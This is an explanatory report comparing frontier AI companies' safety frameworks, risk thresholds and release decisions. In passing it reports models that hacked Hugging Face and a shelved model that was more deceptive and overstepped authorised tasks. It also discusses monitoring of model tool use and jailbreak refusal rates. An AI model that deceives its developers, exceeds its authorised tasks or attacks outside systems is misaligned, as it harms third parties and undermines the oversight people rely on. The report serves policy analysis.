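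Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives its conclusions on misaligned AI in words. For example, it calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely". It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, but for both it concludes that catastrophic harm from use inside the company is "likely to be mitigated". Two readers could accept that conclusion and still disagree about the size of the risk.

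### Google DeepMind's critical levels

The main tiers in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company later added harmful manipulation. SaferAI's researchers found it was the only one of the twelve companies to cover manipulation as well as cyberattacks, weapons and automated AI research.

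Google DeepMind (2025) says that the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity and that its assessments end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, another kind of tier, in some areas.

According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before the company can release a model widely. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas also reports that some of the monitoring tools are still in development. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard but calls the section on governance thin. As at the other two companies, the people who judge whether a limit has been reached work for the developer.

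### How clearly do companies state their limits?

SaferAI's researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, the Emirati company G42 at 24% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without new science.

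All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance. The researchers wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept as a probability and a severity, for example a 1% yearly chance of a given number of deaths. Many companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. No company published probability or severity scores for the dangers it had identified.

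A company that states no risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can only guess that level from the safeguards it chooses. They also cannot easily tell when the company has started to accept more risk.

The scores cover what companies have written, so a developer with good practices but a vague document would do badly. The researchers did not judge whether a promised process was well designed. Three of the assessors had also helped to write the risk management framework behind the criteria, and SaferAI had contributed to G42's policy, which came third. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

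### Who else could draw the line?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set a limit. A capability threshold describes what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk, for example by limiting the increase in the chance that criminals use the model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

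They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. The finding on risk tolerance suggests that most companies have skipped the first step.

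Koessler and her colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to ultimately set risk thresholds. The strongest reason is that the people who would suffer from a pandemic or a failed power grid have no say in an AI company's decisions. A regulator can also hold every developer to the same limit, so none of them loses its place in the market by being cautious.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests what such limits might contain for eight kinds of risk. These include discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. The paper recommends thresholds that are "good, not perfect", on the grounds that waiting for complete data would mean acting only after the harm. Its range shows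 that developers who leave rights out of the top tier are choosing to do so. They could write a threshold for discrimination, although it would have to measure the model's behaviour rather than an advanced ability.

Some companies now argue for outside limits too. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove that their models are safe, and whether the proof is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards so that developers do not look for the weakest. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them.

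OpenAI has taken a similar position on AI that improves itself without human help. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, states that on 1 December 2026 OpenAI proposed that leading developers share a set of capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first test would be whether people can monitor the model well enough. OpenAI argues partly that common rules would keep cautious companies from losing out commercially.

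That reasoning is sound, but the proposal does not specify who would judge the evidence. A group of developers could agree on a limit that suits them all. A regulator has fewer conflicts of interest but knows less about the newest models, and may take years to change a rule. The public could be asked directly, but rewording a question about rare disasters can reverse the majority's answer.

Dividing the work would ease some of these difficulties. A public body could decide how much risk of a given severity is tolerable, which is mainly a question of values. Developers and outside experts could then work out which test scores and safeguards meet that limit, and the public body could check their work. Aviation regulators already do something similar with probability ceilings, though they have far better data on accidents.

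### Should benefits offset the risk?

Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. Under OpenAI's framework, which has no such step, an advisory group considers the model's abilities, the harm they could lead to, the safeguards and the risk from competitors' models, then decides whether the remaining risk is small enough.

Kaplan and Garrick's argument that no risk is acceptable in isolation favours Anthropic's approach, but a developer that counts only the extra risk from its model should also count only the extra benefit. Suppose releasing Heron would save 500 lives a year through better diagnosis and cause 100 expected deaths through misuse. If hospitals could use an existing, safer model to save 450 of the same patients, Heron would save only 50 more lives, and its release would lead to a net loss of 50 lives rather than a net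 gain of 400.

A developer can also usually delay a model's release instead of cancelling it. If another two months of work on Heron's safeguards would prevent most of the misuse, the delay would lose two months of better diagnosis, or about 83 lives in the first example. The developer should compare that loss with the deaths the extra work would prevent. If the risk is small, it might still be right to release the model at once.

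It is harder to decide which benefits to include. Anthropic argues that if careful developers fell behind, they would lose their ability to do safety research and the least careful companies would set the pace. This may be true, but it is a reason to release almost any model that keeps the company competitive. If Anthropic gave that benefit a large value, the weighing would almost always favor release.

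The people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. A company could reasonably weigh benefits against moderate risks, where mistakes are limited and often correctable, but keep a fixed limit for mass-casualty harms, however large the estimated benefits.

### Did the tiers decide?

Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed release only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons, but could no longer rule it out.

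The tier changed how Anthropic released the model but did not stop the release. The uncertain result ruled out the first route, so Anthropic had to take the second, which required filters against requests for help with weapons and better protection against theft. Anthropic might have added some of these protections anyway, though it counts the pressure its policy put on staff to prepare them among the policy's successes.

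OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the product as High for biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as OpenAI's general practice when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The safety margin mattered as much as the threshold in both companies' 2025 decisions, because a rule that required proof of danger would have allowed both products to be released with fewer safeguards.

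The first Critical rating came in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer.

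OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release that summer, but the tier was only one of the causes. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after two of its other models hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) separates some of the tier's effects from those of other causes. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also required its strictest security for work on the model because of the possible Critical rating.

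OpenAI released Astra in early September, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted to selected users. The company judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Its published evidence included a refusal rate of 91.5% on attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once:

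1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Other layers, such as filters and account checks, would then have to stop the attacker. The refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI did not compare that risk with a numerical limit.

The rating also affected who could use a more specialised model. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. This let defenders use the model without making it available to everyone. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped to find 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet.

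GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI holding back a model, but a capability tier does not seem to have been the reason. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled a release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

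Those tests measure what a model tends to do, while the High and Critical ratings measure what it can do. OpenAI had just released an earlier Astra model rated Critical, so the rating alone did not block a release. It may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI demands a very high standard of alignment from models this good at hacking. The company might have accepted a deceptive model with weaker abilities.

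Anthropic activated part of its policy again in November 2026, shortly before it went public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Critics at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, objected to what they saw as a race towards AI that can build itself.

### When the limits moved

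Anthropic made the largest change to its own limits in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy was to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It turned the stricter standards into recommendations for the whole industry and promised to follow them only where it could be confident that its relevant competitors were doing the same.

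Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that the world could end up less safe if it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument has some merit, since a lone pause would not stop a competitor from releasing a dangerous model. But any developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none will pause. Accepting it also weakens the advance commitment that is the main advantage of tiers. Anthropic's new public goals for safety work are not binding, although the company has promised to grade its own progress towards them.

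The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra, it was still planning the revision. Some of Astra's training continued under new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

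If the new requirements were strict enough, OpenAI could fairly argue that they were the missing standard and that the work that met them was therefore allowed. But OpenAI was still writing the standard when it already had a model that might need it and was losing time and money to the delay. Outsiders could have checked the decision more easily if OpenAI had specified the standard in 2025.

A company can also drop a threshold before it has any effect. SaferAI's researchers report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

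A change to a threshold may be a correction rather than a weaker promise, because early limits may be badly worded or turn out to measure the wrong thing. SaferAI's researchers recommend that companies publish a log of changes with their reasons, so that outsiders can tell the difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 records changes to two thresholds since the previous edition, one for automated AI research and one for new chemical and biological weapons.
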